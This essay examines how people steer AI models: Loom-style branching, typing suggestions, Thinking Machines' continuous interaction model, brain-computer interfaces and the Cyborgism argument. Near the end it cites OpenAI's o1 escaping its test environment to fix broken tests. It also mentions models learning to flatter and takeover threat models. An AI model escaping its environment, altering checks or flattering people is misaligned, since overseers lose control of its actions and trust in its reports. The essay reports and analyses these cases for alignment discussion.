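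Many choices convey less information than the maximum, or convey information of little use. Gwern, another pseudonymous writer, did a similar calculation in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* for a picture of an eye in a jar, which was made with the image generator Midjourney. By Gwern's count, the picture took at most 65 bits of human input. About 20 came from an eight-word prompt, another 20 from five to ten rounds of picking one image out of four, and most of the rest from a style setting and Gwern's ratings of earlier images. A typical blog illustration, the first result from a prompt of one to three words, takes fewer than 10 bits. Gwern guesses that the extra bits took around a hundred times the effort, partly because many of the rejected images were malformed.

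The total of 65 bits is not a true upper limit, because Gwern counts more than 9,000 past ratings as 13 bits by taking the logarithm of 9,000, but each rating could carry a bit or more on its own. The point about malformed images still holds, and it applies to text. If seven of the researcher's eight branches contradict her previous paragraph, picking the eighth uses 3 bits without letting her choose where the argument goes next. A more reliable model would leave more of her choices free for steering.

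The branches also have to differ for the choice between them to matter. janus almost always uses base models in Loom because their outputs vary so much between runs, while *Cyborgism* describes ChatGPT as tending to answer the same question in a similar way each time. A user who picks from eight versions of one careful answer still nominally conveys 3 bits, but her choice hardly changes the result.

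A newer tool of the same type, *textile*, works with current models from several companies. It offers three branches at a new node, so a choice there conveys at most 1.6 bits, and it can stop generating after a word, a sentence or a paragraph. In its "auto-loom" mode, the model generates the branches, picks one and repeats this for up to 25 rounds. The screen still shows a tree, but the person contributes nothing after the opening text unless she steps in.

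### Comments on a train of thought

Loom users adapt to the model by learning what kind of opening it continues well and interfering as little as they can. In 2024, some people working on cyborgism tried the reverse with *Pantheon Interface*, where a person writes a series of short thoughts, as if in a diary, and AI characters called daemons comment as they keep writing. Its developers describe this as the AI prompting the person.

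A daemon is a chat model with a set of written instructions. When the software calls one, usually at random, it sends the model the person's thoughts so far on the current branch, but none of the daemons' earlier comments. The default daemons' first instruction is to write a long list of possible comments. Later instructions narrow the list, and the person sees only the comment that is finally chosen. Each stage needs another request to the model, so more careful selection takes longer.

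This is Loom's procedure, except that the model chooses. The person doesn't have to read the alternatives, but she can see them only by opening the record behind a comment. One early user who did this thought many of the discarded ideas were better questions than the ones the daemons chose. A developer had often thought so too, and explained that the instructions favoured surprising comments because the daemons otherwise repeated themselves. But someone brainstorming may need an obvious follow-up question.

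### Suggestions while typing

Suggestions inside an editor, familiar to programmers from tools such as GitHub Copilot, offer one short continuation instead of a tree of them. The software sends the model some of the surrounding text and displays the predicted continuation, and the person accepts it with a keystroke or keeps typing.

Pantheon has a version for prose, in which a base model continually predicts the person's next thought from her own stream of thought as she writes, and the interface shows her the prediction. If she has used a separate button to ask a chat model for a summary, the software leaves the request and the answer out of the base model's input, so that the model continues her writing rather than a conversation about it.

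The results depend heavily on what text the software sends to the model. Pantheon's developers first tried to build their daemons from base models, with prompts that set up an interesting character. The user's own writing looked nothing like the prompt, and when it was added, the characters began producing nonsense. Predicting the user's next thought probably works better because the model has only one kind of text to continue.

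Pantheon always shows its predictions, but a suggestion takes time to read even if the person then ignores it. Suppose that accepting one takes no time and saves her typing it. An average volunteer types 52 words a minute and reads 238, so reading a suggestion takes about 22% of the time she would need to type it. The software should therefore show it only if she is more than 22% likely to accept. For an expert typing 120 words a minute, the threshold is 50%, so suggestions that help a slow typist can delay a fast one. Someone who is composing rather than copying may gain more, because she also saves time finding the words, but she may also lose more if the suggestion makes her forget what she was about to write.

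The software can roughly estimate that likelihood from the model's probabilities. If each token has an 80% chance of being the one she wants, a six-token suggestion has a 26% chance of being entirely right, and a seven-token one has 21%, so under the 22% rule the software should stop at six. This estimate is too strict for prose, where she might accept a phrase slightly different from the one she had in mind, but it shows why suggestions should be short where the model's probabilities are low.

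Accepting or rejecting a suggestion conveys at most one bit. If a user accepts a quarter of suggestions, each decision conveys 0.8 bits on average. A rejection is hard to interpret, since the suggestion may have been false, badly phrased or late, or she may never have looked at it. What she types next is much more informative. The software includes that text in its next call to the model, which uses it to make the next prediction.

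Text suggestions mostly save a user from typing words that convey little information. If the model gives the next word a probability of 90%, typing that word conveys only about 0.15 bits. Accepting a predictable phrase lets her use her keystrokes for words the model could not have predicted. This raises the rate at which she can convey useful information, provided that she accepts only what she would have written anyway. If she accepts sentences that merely look fine, the model is supplying the content, and may change what she thinks as well as what she writes.

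### Talking without turns

With all these tools, the person and the model still take turns, in a sense. The person does something, the software calls the model, and the model responds to a finished piece of text. In May 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* presented a system that takes in sound, video and text continuously and can speak at any moment. The company, founded in 2025 by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, calls the problem it wants to solve a "bandwidth bottleneck".

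According to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model*, most voice systems use separate software that detects when the user has finished speaking and only then passes the utterance to the model, which produces a complete reply. The model receives nothing new while the reply plays unless the user interrupts.

Suppose the researcher is talking through a chart of graduate wages. She says "this dip is the pandemic", stops to look more closely, and is about to correct herself. A detector that waits for half a second of silence may treat the pause as the end of her turn. The model then explains how the pandemic affected wages, without detecting that she is frowning and pointing at a different year.

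Thinking Machines Lab argues that turn-taking limits how much of a person's knowledge and judgement can reach the model, and how much of the model's work the person can understand. It says that people rarely know all their requirements in advance, and that developers leave people out of the work because the interface has no room for them. It compares turn-taking to settling a serious disagreement by email instead of in person.

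For evidence, it quotes another developer's documentation for an unnamed frontier model. The benefits were less clear when people used that model interactively, and some users found it too slow. This supports the claim that delay spoils close work with a model, but it doesn't show that close work without delay would beat delegation. The same passage also reports that long autonomous runs brought out the model's coding ability better.

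The new system divides time into slices of 200 milliseconds. In each slice the model processes input and generates output of the same length, and the two alternate in one long sequence of tokens. When the researcher pauses over her chart for 0.8 seconds, the model receives four slices of near-silence and can stay silent too. It learns in training to distinguish pauses for thought from pauses for an answer, rather than relying on a separate detector. The design also lets it translate while she is speaking, or interrupt her to correct mistakes if she has asked it to.

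Five slices a second leaves little time to process them before they reach the model. Many systems first pass sound and images through large separate networks, but this one uses only light processing, and the company trained those parts together with the main network from scratch. The Decoder notes that this saves time but might make the model worse at picking up fine visual details such as text. If so, the researcher may find that it follows her finger better than it reads the labels on her chart.

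The server keeps the whole session in the memory of its graphics processors and adds each slice to the end, so it doesn't have to set up a new request five times a second. An hour of conversation produces 18,000 slices, and the company lists very long sessions as an unsolved problem.

A model that must respond every 200 milliseconds cannot spend a minute on a hard question, so the system has two models. The interaction model stays in the conversation, while a background model does the longer reasoning, searches the web and uses other tools. When the researcher asks whether the fall in graduate wages began before 2022, the interaction model sends the background model the entire conversation, not just the question, and can keep talking with her in the meantime. The background model returns results as it produces them, and the interaction model brings them up when they fit what she is doing.

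Because the conversation is shared, she doesn't have to repeat that she means wages after inflation. Sharing it also puts the interaction model in charge of several decisions that she or fixed rules would make in a turn-based system, such as when to speak, which questions to pass on, and when to mention a result.

### What the tests measured

The company tested a version called TML-Interaction-Small, which has 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for any one token. The table compares it with two models from OpenAI and Google. "Minimal" and "xhigh" are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

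| Test | What it measures | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-realtime-2.0, minimal | GPT-realtime-2.0, xhigh | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD-bench v1 | seconds between the user's turn and the model's | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.63 | 0.57 |
| FD-bench v1.5 | handling of interruptions, "uh-huh", talk meant for others and background speech | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 54.3 |
| Audio MultiChallenge | % of spoken conversations that met every criterion | 43.4 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 26.8 |
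| BigBench Audio | % correct on spoken reasoning questions | 75.7 alone, 96.5 with background model | 71.8 | 96.6 (high setting) | 71.3 |
| QIVD | % correct on spoken questions about a video | 54.0 | 57.5 | 58.2 | 54.7 |
| HarmBench | % of harmful text requests refused | 99.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.0 |

These figures are the developer's own, except for its rivals' scores on Audio MultiChallenge and BigBench Audio, which come from two outside testers, Scale AI and Artificial Analysis. The press reports repeat them. The FD-bench v1.5 score is 1.7 times that of GPT-realtime-2.0 on its minimal setting and 1.4 times that of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, so VentureBeat's *Is AI leaving the era of "turn-based" chat?* overstates the lead when it describes the score as nearly double those of the main competitors.

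The lead on FD-bench v1.5 is still large, and the test covers the problem the system was designed to solve. But the test plays prerecorded audio to the model, so what the simulated user says never depends on what the model does. It can show that a model stays quiet when someone coughs or talks to a colleague, but not that a person and a model get more done together.

Faster responses save little time. In a ten-minute conversation with 40 replies, answering in 0.40 seconds instead of 1.18 saves 31 seconds, or about 5% of the time. Compared with Gemini's 0.57 seconds, it saves 7 seconds. Any large productivity gain from interaction models would have to come from catching misunderstandings early or using what the camera shows, and none of these tests measures either.

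Rival models that reason for longer do better on some harder tasks. GPT-realtime-2.0 on xhigh beats the new model by five points on Audio MultiChallenge, and by 95.2% to 89.7% on a test of following written instructions, though it takes four times as long to reply. The background model closes most of the gap on BigBench Audio. In a test that combines speech with tools, the two-model system succeeded on the first attempt 68% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-realtime-2.0 on xhigh. The weakest result is on QIVD, where someone performs an action on video and asks about it. Every rival in the table scored higher, even though the system is promoted partly for its ability to watch.

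The company also built or adapted five tests of abilities that turn-based systems mostly lack. In one, the model has to count someone's exercise repetitions aloud while watching. In another, it has to remind the user to breathe every four seconds. The company reports that existing models stay silent or answer wrongly. The difference is real, but the tests were bound to favour the new design. On one of them, CueSpeak, a model can get full marks only by talking at the same time as the user, which turn-based systems cannot do.

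### Safety tests and what has come out since

For safety training, the company turned written refusals into speech so that the model would learn to refuse in a natural spoken style. It included examples of unnecessary refusals to teach the model when not to refuse. It also used automated multi-turn attacks to produce training data for long spoken conversations.

The only safety score Thinking Machines Lab published is on HarmBench, where all the models it tested refused between 98 and 100% of requests. HarmBench uses text, so it is weak evidence of how a model would handle a request that someone builds up over half an hour of talk, or makes partly by holding something up to the camera. A continuous system may also begin to answer before it has heard the whole request, which leaves less time to check either the request or the reply. The company seems aware of the gap. Its *Announcing Interactivity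 Research Grants* (2026) offered awards of $100,000 and listed as open problems independent evaluation and detecting dangerous requests across sound, video and text in time to respond.

The system also needs a reliable internet connection, and the company's larger models are too slow to run this way. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026) adds that the company has not disclosed the training data, the price, or the design of the background model.

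The company planned a limited preview of its interaction model within months and a wider release later in 2026. It has since released other models that are easy to confuse with the interaction model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) announced a model in July that anyone can download and that accepts text, images and audio, but it mentions the interaction model only as an earlier preview. A successor, Inkling 2 Small, does not support audio, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. No wider release of the interaction model seems to have followed, and nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of it.

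### Who decides what

| | Loom | Suggestions while typing | Interaction model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction widened | model to person, through several continuations at once | person to model, through fewer keystrokes for the same text | both, through speech, video and timing |
| Delay | half a minute or more of reading per choice | a second or two of reading per suggestion | about 0.4 seconds per turn, longer for background work |
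| Who chooses the words | the model drafts, the person picks and edits | the person, except where she accepts | each chooses its own |
| Who chooses the moment | the person | the software | either side, at any time |

Loom is the slowest of the three and gives the user the most control over the text. She decides where to branch and can undo any decision, while a spoken reply ends before she can compare it with another. The interaction model responds fastest and takes in the most information without any effort from her, but she gets only one of its possible replies.

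Settings can change these roles as much as the choice of tool does. A Loom-type editor in automatic mode gives the person less control than an ordinary chat window, where she at least decides after each reply whether to continue. If the researcher tells an interaction model to stay quiet until asked, she regains control over when it speaks but loses the interruptions that might have alerted her to her mistake about the chart.

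## Would brain-computer interfaces remove the limit?

A brain-computer interface can turn signals from the nervous system into text, speech or commands, so people can use it without their hands or voice. If typing and talking are what slow people down, such an interface might let them instruct a model much faster. The best implants so far have let a paralysed man write about as fast as an average typist. Several founders expect far higher speeds, and some of them argue that people must merge with AI to keep any say over it.

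### From brain signals to a sentence

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed one man who used a speech implant at home for 19 months. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* identifies him as Casey Harrell. He has ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, and only people who knew his speech well could still understand it. In 2023 surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles used for speech. When he tries to say a word, the neurons there still send commands that his muscles can't carry out properly. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) compares this kind of decoding to repairing a broken wire, because it intercepts a motor command and doesn't read thought.

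Every 20 milliseconds, the software reduces the electrodes' signals to 512 numbers. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses these numbers to estimate how likely it is that Harrell is producing each of the 39 phonemes (basic sounds) of American English. The estimates are noisy, so a language model searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the sequence that fits them best. After he finishes, a large language model ranks the leading candidates again, and the system can read the top-ranked sentence aloud in a copy of his old voice. The system typically takes 1.8 seconds to settle on the final sentence.

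In simplified form, each candidate sentence *w* gets a score:

score(*w*) = log *S*(*w*) + λ log *L*(*w*)

*S*(*w*) is how well the sounds of the sentence match the neural network's estimates, *L*(*w*) is the probability the language model gives the sentence, and λ sets how much the language model counts.

Suppose the researcher writing about the American economy had such an implant and tried to say "graduate wages held". The sounds favour "held" over "fell" by 3 to 1, but the language model favours "fell" by 10 to 1. With λ at 1, the combined odds favour "fell" by 10 to 3, so the screen shows "graduate wages fell", a fluent sentence that contradicts what she meant.

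### Speed and accuracy so far

The table compares Harrell's results with those of two other studies from 2025. Littlejohn and colleagues built a system that turns attempted speech into a voice with a delay of about a second, and *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) summarises its results. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* tested whether people could just imagine the words instead of trying to say them. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives the rate of ordinary conversation as 160 words a minute.

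| Study and task | Participants | Words a minute | Errors | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card and colleagues, copying aloud | 1 | 31 | under 1% of words | 125,000 words |
| Card and colleagues, copying silently | 1 | 50 | 3.5% of words | 125,000 words |
| Card and colleagues, own sentences at home | 1 | 56 | 47% of sentences not fully right at first | 125,000 words |
| Littlejohn and colleagues, general sentences | 1 | 48 | – | 1,024 words |
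| Littlejohn and colleagues, set phrases | 1 | 91 | – | 50 phrases |
| Inner speech, small vocabulary | 3 | – | 14–33% of words | 50 words |
| Inner speech, large vocabulary | 2 | – | 26–54% of words | 125,000 words |
| Ordinary conversation | | 160 | | |

With the implant, Harrell communicated at 56 words a minute, up from six or seven with a head-controlled mouse or an interpreter, and kept a full-time job. But 56 words a minute is only slightly faster than the 52 that Dhakal and colleagues measured for the average typist, and about a third of conversational speed.

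The 99% accuracy and the 56 words a minute come from different conditions. Harrell reached 99% when he copied sentences aloud at 31 words a minute. At home he chose his own words, and the system got 53% of 183,060 sentences completely right at the first attempt. He corrected another 13% and rated 26% "mostly correct", a rating he used when at least about two-thirds of the words were right. He often ran several sentences together, which makes these figures look worse because one wrong word keeps the whole utterance from counting as completely right. Littlejohn and colleagues' general sentences were an easier test because each had appeared in the training data about seven times on average.

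Neuralink, the implant company Elon Musk founded, announced on 28 October that one participant had reached a higher speed of 75 words a minute, with 5.8% errors and a vocabulary of 125,000 words, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026). *«Телепатия»* (2026) reports that he did so in his first week and that Neuralink published the result on X. No peer-reviewed paper supports it yet. If the result holds up, it is clearly faster than Harrell's but still less than half the speed of conversation.

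According to Neuralink figures reported in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse, and several participants with its implant have matched them. Neuralink has also let one participant give commands to an agent built on Grok, the model from Musk's company xAI. That system was a prototype, and Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that the company released no data on its speed or accuracy.

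### Reading the brain without surgery

Few healthy people would have brain surgery to use a chatbot. Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, hopes to make surgery unnecessary. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports that the company launched in January with $252 million in seed funding from investors including OpenAI. The company plans to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes" and to send and receive information by ultrasound. It says it is thinking "in decades rather than years".

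The skull is a large part of the difficulty because ultrasound loses resolution as it passes through, as R&D World explains. Giving chosen neurons genes that make them visible to ultrasound might help, but it raises safety problems of its own. In June, another company, Aleph, published a detailed 3D image of the blood vessels in a living brain, taken through the intact skull (*Ultrasound imaging of the brain*, 2026). Aleph wants to infer neural activity from blood flow, but the image contains no decoded thoughts. Blood flow also changes over seconds, while Harrell's decoder updates every 80 milliseconds. Investors are still funding this work, and Constantin's *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (2026) reports $13.5 million for a further ultrasound start-up, Bridge Neurotech.

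Conduit is trying to turn thoughts into text. It records brain activity from outside the head along with what the person is writing, and trains a model on this data to predict text with a similar meaning. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, reports that each tenfold increase in hours of data brings the same improvement in the predictions. She gives no speed or word error rate, and similarity of meaning is a risky substitute for them. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) warns that such scores can look impressive while containing little information about individual words, because a model can score much higher by tracking the context or even by knowing when in the session a recording was made.

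Bashkansky's predictions go well beyond this. She imagines that in 2027 she wears a headband and glances at a plot, some paragraphs and some equations for ten seconds each, and the decoder turns her vague reactions into three instructions for an agent. By 2030, AI models take in her encoded thoughts directly, including mental images, and by 2035 the device also writes to her brain. She calls these scenes optimistic but highly plausible. The three instructions total 48 words in half a minute, or 96 words a minute, so even the imagined headband is slower than talking. It would, however, save her the effort of putting her reactions into words.

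### Whose sentence is it?

That saving comes from the language model, which has to supply whatever the sensor misses. Speech implants already depend on this. In a 2021 study by Moses and colleagues, a language model cut the median word error rate by 35 percentage points, according to *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*. *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) attributes much of the progress on a standard benchmark to language modelling rather than to extracting more of the neural signal. Without an external language model, the decoder in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) got 23.8% of characters wrong.

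Some of this help is harmless, such as fixing misplaced breaks between words, which were the most common errors in Khanday and colleagues' system. But the language model also shifts every sentence towards what people usually say. It is most likely to replace surprising words, which carry the most information. The result reads fluently, so the user may not notice.

Harrell could check each sentence before sending it, but Bashkansky's headband has "auto-send" switched on, so the agent starts work before she has seen the order. The decoder turns her annoyance at a paragraph into an order to rewrite it with a particular tool. She may be delighted with the result, but the remedy came from the decoder. *Don’t put words in my mouth* (Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues, 2025) found that hearing speech can falsely activate a decoder, so one may also respond when the user isn't trying to say anything.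 In Neuralink's speech trial, a Grok model also generates the voice, as GeekWeek's *Pierwszy taki implant mózgowy od Elona Muska* describes, so it may supply some of the tone.

Bashkansky replies that decoding need not be perfect, because a language model and the context can help interpret a noisy brain signal, much as a map and a route help locate a car from a noisy GPS signal. This is a good answer for routine requests. It is weaker for an original argument, because the model and the context help only when the thought can be predicted from them.

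How much control a decoder gives its user also depends on what it replaces. Before the implant, Harrell relied on interpreters who worked out what he was saying, so a decoder he can correct may well give him more control over his words. A healthy user would be replacing a keyboard, which adds nothing to what they type.

### The argument for merging

Bashkansky quotes both Altman and Musk making the case for merging in 2017. Altman's version starts from conflict. If two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight, so "a merge is probably our best-case scenario". Musk's version is about identity. With a tight enough symbiosis, he said, the AI "wouldn't be 'other'", and would relate to a person's cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, a set of older structures involved in emotion. Together they suggest an argument with four premises:

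1. AI will overtake people, who will then lose a conflict with it or stop mattering.
2. People can't keep up mainly because their connection to machines is too slow.
3. A brain interface can make that connection much faster.
4. An AI connected closely enough to a person will share that person's aims.

If AI does overtake people, merging would protect them only from the AIs they had merged with. A company could run the same model unmerged, without waiting for a person, and would often have a commercial reason to do so.

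### Muscles or thought?

Harrell's muscles did slow him down. When he mouthed his words instead of trying to voice them, his speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. In slides for a German Ethics Council hearing, Willett (2025) quotes Harrell comparing attempted speech to being "stuck in quicksand". Willett hypothesizes that imagined speech could be faster for people with paralysis, though for now it produces many more errors.

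A healthy person's muscles are a much smaller obstacle. Zheng and Meister's estimate of about 10 bits a second also covers tasks that involve hardly any movement, which suggests that much of the limit lies in thought. An implant that intercepts speech commands can't deliver them faster than the brain issues them. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink's speech trial aims for 140 words a minute, which is slower than conversation, although Musk promised on 30 October that output bandwidth would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years".

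*The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs*, by the implant maker Paradromics, disputes that 10 bits a second captures everything worth reading. The company says that speech also conveys emotion and emphasis, and that its device measured more than 200 bits a second of "brain state information" in preclinical tests. The point about emotion is fair, but the 200-bit figure measures what the device can record, which may be far more than a person means to communicate.

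A better reason for optimism is that people can picture things they struggle to describe. Aleph cites research that used MRI scans to reconstruct the pictures people were looking at. If an interface could do the same for imagined pictures, a designer could send a sketch without drawing it. But the research doesn't yet show a gain in bandwidth, because a camera can already send what a person sees.

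### Would a faster link make the model safer?

A model's aims come mostly from its training. If those aims are wrong, a faster connection will give the model more precise information about what a person wants but won't correct its aims. Musk's comparison with the cortex assumes that the person and the model share aims, which is the point in question. The parts of a brain develop together and live or die together, while a model on a company's servers keeps running after its user dies, and the company can retrain it without asking the user.

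Even an implant that doubled conversational speed would let a person send only 320 words a minute, far fewer than a model can write. The speech implants in these trials only read from the brain, so they would not help anyone take in a model's output faster. If a person overseeing an agent needed five seconds to understand each decision and the agent made one every second, she could judge only one in five, even if her verdicts reached it instantly. A faster link would help her send a verdict once she had decided, but if she only wanted to stop the agent, pressing a key would work nearly as well.

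*Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026) offers advocates a better reply. It distinguishes alignment by control, which constrains the machine from outside, from alignment by integration, which couples the machine to human values and intentions. Pugnet expects control to hold for a few years but thinks that ultimately "only integration will last". Bandwidth is only one of three benefits he expects from brain interfaces. The brain would also serve as a blueprint for an aligned intelligence, and AI could train on brain recordings to learn what people value without having to infer it from what they write and make.

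A brain-computer interface could change a model's aims if developers used its recordings as training data, which would answer the objection that it leaves those aims alone. For example, people might rate an answer highly because it reads well, even though they half doubt it. If brain recordings revealed the doubt, developers could train the model on that instead of the rating.

A brain-computer interface would not be as direct as Pugnet hopes. Harrell's decoder learned from sentences he was copying or had confirmed, and Conduit's learns from what people wrote, so both still depend on words to interpret brain activity. Momentary approval also isn't a considered value, and a model trained to produce approval in the brain might learn to flatter people more effectively. Using the human brain as a blueprint wouldn't guarantee good aims either, because many people have had harmful ones.

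Timing is another problem, because Pugnet expects control to last a few years, while Merge Labs is planning on a scale of decades. If both are right, integration will arrive long after control has failed. Pugnet could take that as a reason to build brain interfaces faster, but it is at least as good a reason to work on making control last longer.

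## How does augmenting a person differ from building an autonomous agent?

People who want to merge with AI hope that a close enough connection will give a model the right aims. Cyborgism instead connects a person to a model that has no aims of its own, so that the person alone directs their joint work. An autonomous agent, by contrast, decides for itself how to reach a goal. But tools tend to become more like agents as their makers improve them, and some current products are hard to classify as one or the other.

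### The argument for cyborgism

Nicholas Kees and janus wrote *Cyborgism* in 2023 for people working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI was planning to train AI research assistants that would take over more and more of this work while people supervised them. Kees and janus thought that building such assistants would hasten the very danger that alignment research tries to prevent. Their argument has five steps:

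1. Unless people coordinate to prevent it, a powerful autonomous agent will eventually take control of the future from them.
2. A base model isn't such an agent, because it predicts how a text will continue and doesn't pursue goals.
3. It lacks some abilities that agents need, and developers who add them bring dangerous agents closer.
4. People already have those abilities and can supply them while they work with the model.
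5. Tool builders should therefore widen the channel between people and base models, and leave the nature of the models alone.

A base model lacks the ability to keep to a goal, stay coherent over a long text, keep track of the real world, and behave reliably. Coherence is hard because everything the model writes becomes part of the text it has to continue. One mistake makes further mistakes more likely, since a document with one error usually contains others.

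Kees and janus saw uses for these weaknesses. A base model can start a problem again with no memory of the approach that failed, and it will reason from a plainly false premise. Its outputs also vary widely, which is bad for a company whose chatbot must never give a terrible answer but good for someone who reads many drafts and keeps one. If one draft in twenty is excellent, a person who reads twenty has a 64% chance of finding at least one excellent draft, while a model whose drafts are all merely decent would give her no chance.

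Kees and janus also reject two kinds of AI that seem safer than agents, which they call genies and oracles, after the blogger Scott Alexander. A genie carries out an order and then waits for the next one, so it needs all of an agent's skills and lacks only the broader goals. An oracle just answers questions, but it needs nearly as many skills. To work out how best to stop global warming, it has to aim for a correct answer instead of a plausible continuation, split the question into parts and have a good deal of information about the present. Kees and janus compare it to an agent in a box. They object that building an oracle requires much of the work of building an agent, and they leave open whether an oracle would be safe to use.

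They similarly worry that post-training narrows what a user can get out of a model and gradually makes the model more goal-directed, so she has to work through its preferences.

### Who is steering?

*Cyborgism* says that in a cyborg, "the human is the only one steering". Kees and janus use "steering" to mean making many small pushes in one direction. Each push achieves little on its own, but together they add up because they all serve the same preference.

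Suppose every sentence in the researcher's draft leans slightly towards or away from blaming AI for the fall in graduate hiring, and she pays no attention to the lean. If the direction is random, with equal odds, one side will typically be ahead by about 6 sentences after 40, and by about 20 after 400. If the model leans towards blaming AI in 60% of sentences, that side will be ahead by about 8 after 40 and by about 80 after 400. She would struggle to detect the bias after 40 sentences, but by 400 it would determine what the draft argues.

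A base model can have such a bias without having a preference, because its training data may contain more essays on one side. Kees and janus distinguish agents from base models by what happens after a disturbance. An agent tends to return to its course, while a base model continues from whatever the text now contains. The researcher could check this by replacing the blame in a paragraph with the opposite claim and generating several more paragraphs. She is still steering the text if they build on her claim, but if they return to blaming AI, and do so again after further edits, something else is steering it too.

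Someone who picks among a base model's continuations probably passes this check. Her choices can supply nearly all of the text's direction even if they supply only 1% of its information, because the model never makes a less accurate prediction to lead the text somewhere. However, one reader of the essay pointed out that texts have authors and characters, who can have goals. If the draft reads like the work of a campaigner against AI, the model will continue it with more campaigning. The person choosing can correct this by rewriting the opening, provided she notices it.

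A trained assistant is a harder case. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public. The card describes the model as "opinionated" and less likely than its predecessors to give way when a user disagrees. When Anthropic showed the model its constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, and asked whether it endorsed the document, all 25 responses began with a yes. By Kees and janus's definition, a person who writes with this model shares the steering with it.

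Kees and janus called an AI's preferences "nearly always entirely opaque". A published constitution makes them less opaque, but only to the extent that the training worked, and asking the model is a poor way to find out whether it did. All 25 endorsements included the caveat that a model trained on a document might endorse it for that reason alone. Preferences separate from the user's can still be useful. Anthropic's researchers reported that the model sometimes spotted things they had missed, which is less likely with a model that only continues the user's line of thought.

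An agent that asks permission at every step leaves the person in control but doesn't let her steer much. Feng and colleagues would rate its autonomy as low, but Kees and janus would still call it an agent. They warn that anyone who gets a system to do what agents typically do has probably built one, even if it can't act without approval. Suppose this agent asks the researcher to approve 100 steps and she refuses five. Her answers convey about 0.29 bits each on average, or 29 bits in all, and they only concern steps the agent proposed. She can stop it from emailing an economist, but she can't use a yes or no to send it to the archive where she would have looked first.

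### Objections from readers

Readers of *Cyborgism* questioned its claim about steering. One commented that the most fundamental objection to becoming a cyborg is that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg she becomes part of. The reply was that this question is critical and that the whole point of the project is to keep people fully in control, but it offered no test of whether they are. The essay lists a formal account of agency as unfinished work, and concedes that without one people might build systems they don't really direct.

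Another reader thought failure might look more like the person and the machine ending up with a goal that neither had at the start than like a power struggle between them. Suppose the researcher likes bold claims and picks the boldest of eight continuations. The model then continues in a bolder style, and she again picks the boldest. After fifty choices, the essay predicts the end of salaried work, a conclusion she never wanted even though she made every choice.

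A reader called Flipnash, who had worked with language models in a similar way, described losing the barrier between one's own thoughts and the generated text, much as a player stops noticing the game controller. janus had experienced this too and designed interfaces to encourage it, believing that a good interface should be "invisible". But someone who can't tell which thoughts are her own can't easily tell whether she is directing them. janus's partial answer was that seeing several continuations side by side shows how arbitrary any one is. That helps in Loom, but less with a tool that offers only one suggestion.

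One sympathetic commenter concluded that the claim about steering captures an important truth but is false if stated without conditions. That seems right, because the person's share of the steering depends on the model and on how closely she reads.

Other readers doubted that cyborgism would achieve much, because the person would remain the slow step and limit the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). One commenter would be very surprised if research sped up by even 50%. That estimate implies that the model could take over less than a third of the work, if its share took no time. The reply was that fully autonomous AI will eventually outcompete people who steer models, but that better tools could keep those people in the loop for longer. Another reader pointed out that the limit also has an advantage, since a cyborg with bad aims would have to wait for a person and so couldn't improve itself explosively.

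### Why tools drift towards autonomy

Kees and janus expected two pressures to work against their own proposal. One is that the easiest way to make a system more useful is often to let it decide more. In *Cyborgism*'s example, a missile's designer can improve its shape and aim but can't predict the wind, so accuracy stops improving until she adds an onboard computer to correct the course. A writing tool could change in the same way, with each addition saving the researcher time but taking a decision away from her. It might first check her references, then search for missing ones, and then decide which section needs more evidence and write that section.

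A tool can become more useful without becoming more like an agent, as Wikipedia does when it becomes more accurate. But Kees and janus found it hard to imagine a highly capable AI system that stayed as passive as an encyclopedia.

The other pressure comes from the records these tools produce. When the researcher picks one of eight branches, the software can also store the seven she rejected. Forty choices in one text give 280 comparisons between a passage she preferred and one she didn't, and a thousand such texts give 280,000. Developers can use such comparisons in post-training. A model trained on hers might learn to choose much as she does, and an automatic mode like the one in *textile* could then make the choices in her place.

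Kees and janus wrote that it would always be tempting to automate people's direction of models in this way. Yet their long-term plan includes training models on data from cyborgs at work, to bring the models more "in sync" with their users. They add in a footnote that this could end up making the models more agentic. The tension is serious because a model that predicts its user's next choice well enough can work with little input from her.

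Companies also build agents on purpose. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that they do so because users want agents. It adds that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven, even if its developers don't want that. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

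### Gwern's case against tools

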